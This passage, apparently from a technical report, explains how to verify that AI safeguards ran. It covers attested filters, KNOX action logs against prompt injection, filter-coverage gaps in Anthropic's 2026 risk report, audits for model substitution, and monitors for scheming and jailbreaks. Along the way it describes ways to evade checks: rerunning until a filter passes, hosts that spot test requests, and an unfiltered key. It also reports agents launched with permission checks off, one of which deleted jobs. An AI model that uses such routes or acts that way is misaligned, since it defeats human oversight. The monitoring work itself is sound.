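| Step | Ordinary machine | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the answer, content filter test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
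| Fact checker | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer, fact checker test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Producing the attestation | – | 0.10 s | – |
| Checking it, on the user's side | – | 0.005 s | – |

The slowdown comes from encryption and from the network relays that a program inside the TEE needs to communicate outside it. A filtered answer takes about 3.5 seconds with a proof, compared with 2.5 seconds without one. With the fact checker, the wait grows from 18 to 23 seconds, but most of that time is spent on the fact checking itself. The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Checking a proof takes about 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for software to check every answer.

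The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one the agent could otherwise run on. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, not counting the language models, which ran on other companies' servers. The agent needs a larger machine because the TEE has to hold the wrapper, its libraries and an operating system in memory. The extra cost could deter a hobbyist but would hardly matter to a firm that spends thousands of dollars a month on model calls.

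The proof doesn't cover those outside servers either, although the wrapper can verify that it has reached the company's real service. The clinic's firm could avoid this problem if the dose filter is a conventional program that compares two lists of medicines, because such a program fits entirely inside the TEE.

### A valid proof on an unsafe answer

A proof is only as useful as the safeguard behind it. Jin and colleagues measured both of theirs on public test collections.

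| Safeguard and label | Share of such items it labelled correctly | Share of these labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, "unsafe" | 54% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3, "safe" | 89% | 87% |
| Loki, "not factual" | 81% | 71% |
| Loki, "factual" | 61% | 74% |

Besides missing 46% of the unsafe items, the content filter raised many false alarms, since 41% of the items it labelled unsafe were harmless.

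The same figures imply that about 23% of the items in the test were unsafe. Of the items that the filter passed, 13% were unsafe. Most services receive far fewer unsafe requests. If 1% of a service's answers were unsafe and the filter performed equally well on them, about 0.5% of the answers that passed would be unsafe. Proof that an answer had passed the filter would therefore lower a user's estimate of the risk from 1% to about 0.5%.

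A dishonest developer can reduce its value further. Because the developer carries messages between the user and the wrapper, it can run the same question several times and deliver whichever approved answer it prefers. If the filter had an independent 46% chance of missing each unsafe answer, at least one of five attempts would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.54⁵ ≈ 95%.

Real attempts would resemble one another, so the true figure could be lower. The user would see one answer and one genuine proof, but not the rejected attempts. A wrapper that numbered every attempt and included the number in the signed statement would make the rejected attempts easier to spot.

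Most users can't tell whether a safeguard is good by reading its code. Jin and colleagues therefore want researchers and developers to agree on which open-source safeguards count as best practice, using shared tests and attempts to break them. Users could then insist on a proof that one of those safeguards ran.

### Proofs for actions as well as answers

An agent can do harm before it writes any answer, for example by emailing a private file. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends the approach to such actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch product reviews from a website, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. One of the reviews might contain hidden instructions to send something else to someone else, an attack called prompt injection.

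Before the agent starts a task, KNOX lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating system functions those tools may use, the regulations that apply, and any conditions for stopping. A monitor compares each action with the list and blocks any that doesn't match. Each action and the monitor's decision go into a signed record. The entries have sequence numbers, and each entry's hash depends on the entries before it, so nobody can remove one from the middle without detection.

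The prototype ran on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, both with protected modes, and the attestations added less than 1% to the running time. That figure isn't comparable with the 25% to 38% above, which is the overhead of moving the whole wrapper into a TEE. Duddu and colleagues intend the system for regulators who observe a model in a test environment before its release, but a live service could keep the same kind of record.

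Some of the monitor's checks are more reliable than others. Comparing a tool call with a list is mechanical, but KNOX uses a language model to decide whether an action complies with a privacy law such as the GDPR, and the model can be wrong. The record then proves that the model allowed the email, but a regulator may still disagree with the decision.

### When the user is the risk

The dose filter protects the clinic, so the clinic has a reason to ask for a proof and to hold back any summary that lacks one. Other safeguards protect the public from the user, and a user who wants help with a biological weapon won't report that an unfiltered answer came without a proof. For these safeguards, proofs on individual requests are of little use unless somebody also checks that every request has one. The important measure is therefore coverage, the share of all requests on which the safeguard ran.

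Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, discloses a large gap in safeguard coverage, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. The gap did not affect requests from Anthropic's customers.

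The cause was a single setting attached to the traffic and meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers received no alerts, and there was no record of the alerts they should have received. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which made a later review possible (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

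For that review, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of these. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) puts the remainder at 440. All but 62 of those came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

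Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Serious help with a biological weapon would probably take repeated conversations over weeks. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous transcripts. Reading the flagged transcripts reveals false alarms, but to estimate how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 missed, staff would also have to read a random sample of those it didn't flag.

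Anthropic also concluded that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, from February 2026, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. A coverage figure from February that left out the same platforms would have been misleading even if it was accurate.

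A route to a model can go unnoticed, as happened in a second incident on those platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

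### One million requests and 985,000 verdicts

To calculate coverage, a provider needs the number of requests and the number of filter verdicts, each from the right source. In an invented example, a provider's models answer 1,000,000 requests in a day, and its filter log contains 985,000 verdicts.

If the provider takes both numbers from the filter log, it will find 985,000 verdicts on 985,000 requests and report 100% coverage even if some requests bypassed the filter, because those requests aren't in the log. The provider should instead count requests in a component that works independently of the filter and that no request can avoid. The best candidate is the program that runs the model, because even a request made with a stolen key has to reach it. A setting that turns off the filter should not be able to turn off this counter.

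With the independent count, coverage is 98.5%. The counts for each route, meaning each path by which requests reach the model, show that the shortfall is not an occasional fault, such as a filter timing out under heavy load.

| Route | Requests counted at the model | Filter verdicts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | 610,000 | 610,000 | 100% |
| Chat app | 290,000 | 290,000 | 100% |
| Cloud partner | 60,000 | 60,000 | 100% |
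| Overnight batch jobs | 25,000 | 25,000 | 100% |
| Contractor platform | 15,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All routes | 1,000,000 | 985,000 | 98.5% |

The total describes nobody's situation. A customer of the public API had full coverage, and a contractor had none.

The risk of misuse also depends on whether the 15,000 missing verdicts are scattered or all on one route. If the filter randomly skipped 1.5% of requests everywhere, somebody who sent 100 harmful requests would have a 78% chance of getting at least one past it, but the filter would still catch many of the others and raise alerts. On the contractor platform, the filter checks no requests and raises no alerts, so a harmful project that needs weeks of conversation is far easier there.

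The counts would have made Anthropic's gap easy to see. Over eleven months, 133 million exchanges average roughly 400,000 a day. If each exchange was one request, a table like this one would have had a row each day showing about 400,000 requests and no verdicts.

### Making the two counts comparable

Comparing totals can fail when the filter produces more than one verdict per request. Suppose the provider's filter times out on 15,000 chat app requests that day and checks each of them twice. The log then contains 1,000,000 verdicts for 1,000,000 requests, and coverage appears complete even though the filter checked no requests from the contractor platform. The provider can avoid this by giving each request a unique number at the model and counting the requests that have at least one matching verdict. If the filter should check both the question and the answer, each request needs one verdict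 of each kind.

Timing will still cause small differences between the counts. A million requests a day is about 12 a second, so if verdicts can arrive up to five seconds after the request, up to about 60 requests won't have a verdict yet when the provider takes its counts. The provider can wait a few seconds before comparing the counts, or allow for a difference of that size.

A provider can make both counts without the text of the conversation. A request number, route, filter version, verdict and time are enough, and at 100 bytes per entry, a million entries take up 100 megabytes. The provider can therefore keep coverage records for years, even for customers whose conversations it deletes immediately. This helps later reviewers, who may not have the transcripts. If Anthropic had kept the contractors' transcripts for only 30 days, its review could have covered about one of the eleven months.

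Some safeguards deliberately check only a sample. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of AI covers every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, 25% of potentially consequential actions from common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use, and, inconsistently, about 0.02% of the rest. A single coverage figure would mean very little here, but the provider can compare the actual number of checks with the planned number on each route. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a million requests in a day should produce about 2,000 checks, usually give or take about 90, so a day with 1,700 would point to a fault. On a route with 500 requests a day, though, the expected number is one, and 37% of days would have no checks by chance. The provider would need about a week without checks to be confident that the monitor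 was off.

### Harmless test items

A filter can also run on every request and record every verdict without anything acting on those verdicts. Counts can't reveal this, so the provider tests for it with a harmless phrase that the filter must always block. The provider sends the phrase along each route and checks that the sender receives a refusal, the log has a new entry, and the alert reaches whoever is on duty.

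The test request has to be handled exactly as a normal user's request would be. If an engineer had sent the test phrase to Anthropic's models from an ordinary contractor account, the model would have answered instead of refusing. The same test sent through the public API would have passed, without showing whether the filter ran on contractors' requests. A test that carries an internal flag may also skip the filter because of the flag.

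| Fault | Requests and verdicts compared for each route | One test item an hour on each route |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is off on one whole route | Finds it | Finds it |
| The filter is missing from 1 of 100 servers on a route | Finds it | 21% chance within a day |
| The filter runs, but nothing acts on its verdicts | Misses it | Finds it |
| A route is missing from the provider's list | Finds it, as requests without a known route | Misses it |
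| The filter runs but overlooks most harmful requests | Misses it | Misses it |

The 21% figure depends on each hourly test reaching a random server. The bottom row needs a test with realistic harmful requests, because recognising one agreed phrase doesn't show that the filter can recognise anything else.

Test items would work for other conditions too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, which Anthropic did not notice until a large later review. Before each run, software inside the test environment could have tried to open an outside web page and stopped the run if the page loaded. The article also quotes Anthropic admitting that filters meant to remove certain transcripts from its training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing. Anthropic could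 have placed a few marked documents in the data before filtering and easily looked for them afterwards.

### Silence as a failure

Without counts or test items, Anthropic could have noticed the gap only from a lack of alerts, which would have been difficult because genuine alerts are rare. Excluding transcripts from Anthropic's own teams and red-teaming, the review flagged 62 in eleven months, about one every five days. The classifiers might have flagged more or fewer than Sonnet 5 did, but a week without an alert from the contractors would probably have seemed normal.

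The filter should therefore record a verdict on harmless requests as well, so that it produces entries regularly while it is working. In the invented example, the contractor platform sends about ten requests a minute, so software can raise an alarm within a minute or two if ten requests arrive and no verdicts follow. As with missing data from a power station, the provider should assume the worse case. It should count any request without a verdict as unfiltered, and report the condition as failed if the request counter stops.

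In a stricter design, the program that runs the model releases no answer until the filter has approved it, much as the wrapper in Proof-of-Guardrail does. Under this design, all 15,000 requests on the contractor platform would have failed, and contractors would have complained on the first morning. But any fault in the filter would also stop the service. That risk is reasonable for a safeguard against biological weapons, but perhaps not for one against rude language.

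Providers will still need exemptions. Red-teamers have to study models without their filters, and Anthropic's flag existed for internal use. But an exemption can spread to traffic for which nobody intended it. In another incident described on rud.is, an agent at Anthropic started other agents with their permission checks switched off because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. These agents were also unmonitored, and Anthropic found out only after one of them had deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

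An exemption is much safer if it has an owner, an expiry date and a separate column in the coverage table. The table then counts each exempt request as one without a verdict and shows the reason beside it. If the table had shown the contractors' traffic as 400,000 exempt requests a day, somebody might well have asked why an internal exemption covered so many.

### Who can check the coverage

A customer can work out the coverage of its own traffic without trusting anyone else's totals. The clinic knows how many letters it sent and can count the summaries that came back with a valid proof. If 197 of 200 summaries have one, coverage is 98.5%, below the clinic's threshold of 99%. The clinic also knows which three summaries lack a proof, so a clinician can go back to those letters.

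When a safeguard protects the public, someone has to know the total for the whole service, and only the provider can count it. The provider could run the request counter inside a TEE and publish an hourly signed table of requests and verdicts for each route. An outside checker could then confirm which program did the counting and that nobody had edited the table. A restart could still hide earlier requests, as with the sequence numbers on receipts.

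Such a table covers only the servers that have the counter. A provider could run the same model on another machine, without a filter or a counter, and the published coverage would still be 100%. Restricting the model's decryption key to approved servers would make this harder, as long as someone other than the provider controls the key.

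## Testing the served model from outside

Unlike filter coverage, attested model identity can show which model answered a request, but only if the provider offers it. Without it, a user can still send questions to the service and study the answers.

Outside tests are meant to detect model substitution, where a host serves a different or degraded model under the advertised name, intentionally or by mistake. They work well when the host answers most requests with a very different model, but badly when the change is small or affects few requests.

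### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Language models generate text partly at random, so a single answer rarely shows which model wrote it. Suppose that when asked to name a fruit, the advertised model answers "apple" 60% of the time and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. Either could have produced one "apple", so the user has to ask many times and compare the share of "apple" answers with 60%.

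*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the service's answers to every prompt follow the same probabilities as the advertised model's, or they differ for at least some prompts. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest host, and its power is how often it flags a host that has changed the model.

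With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the user needs about 150 answers to detect the cheaper model if it writes all of them. If it writes only 10% of them, the share of apples falls from 60% to 59%, and the user needs about 15,000, because a difference one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many requests. A host that substitutes only occasionally is therefore much harder to catch, although it also saves less money.

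The user also has to know the 60% figure. If the developer has published the weights, the user can measure it on a trusted copy. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model such as Claude, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether the service was running the right model to begin with.

### What each kind of access reveals

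Cai and colleagues tried several methods, mainly against hosts that secretly compress a model to 8 bits.

| Method | What the user needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Text answers | It gave its family name at most; questions about its size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time |
| Train a classifier on answers | 10,000 answers from each version | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing |
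| Run a benchmark | Questions with known answers | On a knowledge test, one large model scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% compressed |
| Compare two samples of answers statistically | Text answers and a trusted copy | No better than chance once only 20% of answers came from the compressed model |
| Switch off randomness and look for identical answers | Control of the settings and a trusted copy | Answers to 100 questions never all matched, even with the right model |
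| Compare the probabilities of each word | Probabilities from the service and a trusted copy | The most sensitive method, but values also vary with hardware and software |

In earlier research, the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart by their text with about 98% accuracy. But compressing a model changes its text too little for the classifier to detect.

The probabilities of individual words are much more informative, but the user depends on the provider for them. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not reveal any, and none gave more than the 20 most likely candidates for each word. Several major providers have also removed or restricted a feature that let users raise or lower the odds of chosen words, after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct the probabilities of all possible words.

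### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient test that needs only text from the service. The user sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and has a trusted copy of the model answer each prompt 100 times. The user then scores every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next words the answer's words typically fall. For each prompt, the user records where the service's score ranks among the copy's 100 scores.

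If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. If too many fall near one end, a standard statistical test rejects the claim that the models are the same, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

The table shows how well this worked on three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues averaged statistical power over all substitution rates, from a host that never substitutes to one that always does. A test that flagged hosts at random 5% of the time would score 5%.

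| What the host changed | Average power |
|---|---|
| Compressed the model to 4 bits | 39% to 64% |
| Compressed it to 8 bits | 5% to 13% |
| Added a hidden prompt that weakens its safety behaviour | 86% to 90% |

The test was therefore nearly useless for 8-bit versions of two of the three models. But it reliably detected hidden prompts, which matter more for safety. A hash of the weights would miss these prompts because they don't change the weights.

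Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. The test flagged two commercial hosts of Llama 3.2 in 96% and 99% of trials. It flagged the same models in only 6% to 9% of trials when they ran on a different type of GPU, so hardware alone is an unlikely explanation. The hosts might still have been running the right model with unusual settings. A rival test, which compares answers character by character, flagged a host of another model every time, merely because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

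### Allowing for honest differences

Honest hosts rarely run a model in exactly the same way. They choose different default temperatures, discourage repeated words to different degrees, and may add their own system prompt, usually without documenting any of it. Even with identical settings, different GPUs and serving programs round numbers differently. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and every later word then depends on the changed one.

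*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether any of a range of honest configurations could explain the answers. The method needs the text of 200 answers and a local copy of the advertised model. It works because an honest configuration shifts all the answers together, whereas occasionally substituting another model makes a few answers stand out.

The local copy calculates how surprising each answer is. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the copy gave it, so unlikely words score high. The answer's score is

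*z* = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation.

If the copy's expected total is 40 with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a total of 61 scores 3.5. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers are centered on zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

In an ideal case, fewer than one honest answer in 200 would score that high. Real settings produce more, so Mei and colleagues simulated 16 to 19 honest configurations and set the threshold high enough that all of them would pass. An audit flags a host only if more than five to eight answers score that high, depending on the model and the length of the answers. If a host substitutes 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the wrong model, and nearly half of those may have to score that high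 before the audit flags the host.

Here are the results for a host that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B and answers 10% of requests with something else.

| Substitute | Power, answers of up to 30 tokens | Power, answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
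| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so the substitute's settings evidently matter as well as its weights. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the 33% figure to 62% and the 69% figure to 93%, but the 0% figure did not change.

The audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on any of 26 ordinary hosts, and it stayed below 1% on 23 of them. This is impressive because the researchers did not know the hosts' settings. When they left out configurations that discourage repetition, the audit wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. When they made the rank test tolerate the same range of settings, it lost all power against 10% substitution on short answers. But they had adapted the rank test themselves, and its designers might have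 adapted it better.

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a customer could run it every day. Daily audits would wrongly flag the host with the 6.9% false-alarm rate about 25 times a year, and a host with a 0.2% rate less than once. A single flag is therefore a reason to repeat the audit and question the host, but not to accuse it of fraud.

For the invented clinic that summarises hospital letters, 200 requests is one day's traffic. If model A has public weights, the clinic's software firm could score each day's summaries in the evening. But the firm runs the model at temperature 0, and API-TAIL only fits temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8, so the firm would have to adapt the method first. The audit would also be unsuitable for checking the clinic's 16-bit condition. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit versions as honest configurations, so a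 host that compressed the model would usually pass.

### How a model's maker checks its hosts

Developers of open models have reason to check how hosts run them, since users tend to blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the company's Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a broader set of six checks that Moonshot released in 2026.

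| Check | What it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | An API that doesn't enforce the required settings; a host must pass before the other checks begin |
| OCRBench | Broken image handling, in a five-minute test of reading text in pictures |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Memory bugs and damage from compression, which show up in long mathematical answers |
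| ToolCall | Calls to outside tools at the wrong moment or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete programming tasks |

Anyone can run the first five, but the last is not public because it needs a special test environment. Moonshot's own service provides the reference scores, such as 98.4% on AIME and 91.0% on OCRBench. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The verifier is therefore too slow to warn anyone within minutes, but it suits a customer choosing a host or checking a major update.

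Kimi describes a stark contrast between its own service and a third party's on one benchmark, and says it found such differences to be widespread when it tested other hosts, but it gives no figures for individual hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports figures for individual hosts of a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the same mathematics problems, with reasoning effort set to high, the hosts' scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%.

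Odd scores often have causes other than cheating. Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings, and its API now enforces the right ones when the model reasons before answering. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and applying Moonshot's earlier tool-call test. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, while the engineer's first attempt produced 218.

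The engineer had the right model but found three faults in how vLLM handled its input and output. vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. It also converted empty messages into a format that the model's prompt template printed as stray code, and it discarded valid tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected pattern. After he and Moonshot fixed the prompt, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls with a component that vLLM lacked.

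For customers, this service was badly degraded even though nobody had substituted the model. Outside tests are valuable here because they measure the combined effect of the weights, prompt template, settings and serving program. For the same reason, customers can't use them to identify which of these caused the problem.

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* recommends starting with a quick tool-call test, in which a host should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures of success. OpenAI warns that passing does not guarantee full accuracy and suggests then running benchmarks, with up to 16 attempts at each problem.

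### When the provider recognises the test

These results depend on the host treating test requests like any others. A host that recognises them can run the advertised model only for the tests, much as Volkswagen's cars fully applied their emissions controls only when being tested. Sending more test requests wouldn't help, because the host would run the advertised model for those too.

Fixed public questions carry the greatest risk. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that one version of Moonshot's check replays the official set of prompts, so any host could obtain them. The check is acceptable for a host that wants to find its own mistakes, but passing it is weak evidence that a host is honest. Mei and colleagues cite studies from 2026 that document false claims about models at commercial resellers, and another that shows how a host can fake the patterns testers use to identify a model.

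The rank test and API-TAIL are harder to recognise because they use varied, ordinary prompts and need only one answer to each. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried their method against a provider that knows how it works. A customer's real traffic is the safest test material. If the clinic's firm saves real letters and summaries and scores them later on its own machines, the host never receives a test request it could single out.

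Tests also have to access the system the same way as the users they are meant to protect. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to get harmful content from ChatGPT and succeeded in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app. They could not separate the effect of the app's safeguards from that of the model, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one.

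### Three faults at Anthropic

Faults that affect few requests are the hardest to detect from outside. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three such faults that overlapped in August and early September. The company said that all three were bugs and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed on 4 September and complete on all platforms by 18 September |
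| A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code, from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in how servers select the next token | 25 or 26 August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

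After Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong type of server rose from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

The third fault's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its servers occasionally dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens as most likely. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching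 on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it gives several reasons why these missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token early in an answer may not change the final score. Evaluation results also varied by chance, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

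Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the weights changed, so a hash of them would probably have matched the reference value throughout.

### How many requests the test would have needed

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Assume that Sonnet 4 normally answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly, and 80% when the request goes to the wrong server. The fall in average accuracy, *d*, is then the share of misrouted requests times 0.10. To detect it against a known baseline of 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, a tester needs roughly

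*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / *d*²

requests. The number 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the power, and 0.9 × 0.1 measures how much single results vary by chance.

| Share misrouted | Fall in average accuracy | Requests needed | Time at one request a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (worst hour) | 1.6 points | 2,200 | 36 minutes |
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 0.08 points | 870,000 | 10 days |
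| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's cloud) | 0.018 points | 17 million | Over six months |

The share fell by a factor of 20 between the top two rows, so the number of requests needed rose by a factor of 400. At the clinic's rate of 200 letters a day, 870,000 requests would take almost 12 years. A large provider could send that many in ten days and would probably have noticed the drop by 15 August, about two weeks before Anthropic began its investigation.

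Even that is optimistic, because the tester has to know the baseline to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. If the tester measures it with a second sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1.7 million requests. Any harmless update that moved accuracy by a tenth of a point would also look like the fault. The share in the 16% row lasted only one hour, so the tester would have had to send all 2,200 requests within that hour.

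A test that looks for a specific symptom needs far fewer requests. Suppose that 0.8% of English answers contained stray Thai characters. Normal answers never contain them, so a single case would be evidence of a fault, and a tester would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one in 200 requests. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before it releases changes. Such a check works only for symptoms that somebody has thought of, and the misrouting produced none this distinctive.

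### Sticky routing

The formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching a wrong server. Anthropic's "sticky" routing broke that assumption because it tended to send follow-up requests to the same server.

Suppose a tester sends all 2,200 requests as one long conversation during the worst hour, and they all stay on the server that handled the first. There is a 16% chance that this server is a wrong one, in which case accuracy drops by ten points. Otherwise, the tester sees nothing unusual. The chance of a flag is therefore about 20%, including false alarms, instead of 80%. At the earlier share of 0.8%, even a conversation of 870,000 requests would have less than a 1% chance of reaching a wrong server.

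Splitting the test into 22 conversations of 100 requests each raises the power to about 70%. Starting a new conversation for every request restores it to 80%, as long as the routing doesn't also depend on the tester's account.

Sticky routing makes the fault easier for an affected customer to detect. If nearly all of one customer's requests go to the wrong server, that customer's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the customer can detect the drop with fewer than a hundred requests that have known answers. A customer whose requests go to the right servers sees no change. This fits the contradictory complaints that Anthropic received, and a customer's record of its own results can therefore be more informative than a test of the whole service.

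Anthropic now plans to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. But a provider can detect a routing error without measuring accuracy, by comparing the length of each request with the type of server that handled it. The first mismatch reveals the fault. Outsiders can't see those records, so unless the provider reports the comparison, they have to try to detect a 0.08-point fall in accuracy.

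## Conditions that can be measured only roughly or not at all

Accuracy tests need questions with known answers, and the invented clinic has no such answers for the letters that arrive today. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and articles, notes that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for changes in its inputs and outputs instead. Such a proxy is useful if somebody has checked how closely it follows accuracy, as makers of vaccine vial monitors did for heat and potency. For the six questions below, the link between the proxy and what users care about is weak or unknown.

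### Whether a letter resembles the ones in the tests

The model's error rate of 20 in 1,000 applies to letters like those the software firm tested. A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each new letter by how much it differs from a collection of familiar ones. One common score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text, averaged over its words. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the internal numbers (activations) a model computes from each letter. It measures how far these lie from the average for familiar letters, allowing for how much familiar letters vary. The firm then picks a threshold for calling a letter unfamiliar, such as the score that only 1% of familiar letters exceed.

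Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested both scores on chatbot conversations. They trained a guard model, a filter that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on a deliberately limited collection. This let them test the scores on seven kinds of failure absent from the filter's safety training. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations would raise a false alarm.

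| Kind of unsafe conversation | Caught by the guard model | Caught with both detectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Chatbot tries to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims that a tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
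| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The guard model caught an average of 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds, and the detectors raised this to 39%. (The paper's averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar kind.) The improvement takes fairly little compute. In one family of models, a small guard model with detectors did at least as well as a guard model 20 times its size without them. But the detectors added almost nothing for the bottom three kinds. One reason is that perplexity is an average, so a few odd words among hundreds of ordinary ones barely change it, and a letter with one strange dose in it could pass.

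The detectors also flagged many harmless inputs. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the filter flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the familiar collection reduced this to 7.6%. The score measures unfamiliarity, not danger, so someone has to review what it flags and decide which kinds to add to the collection.

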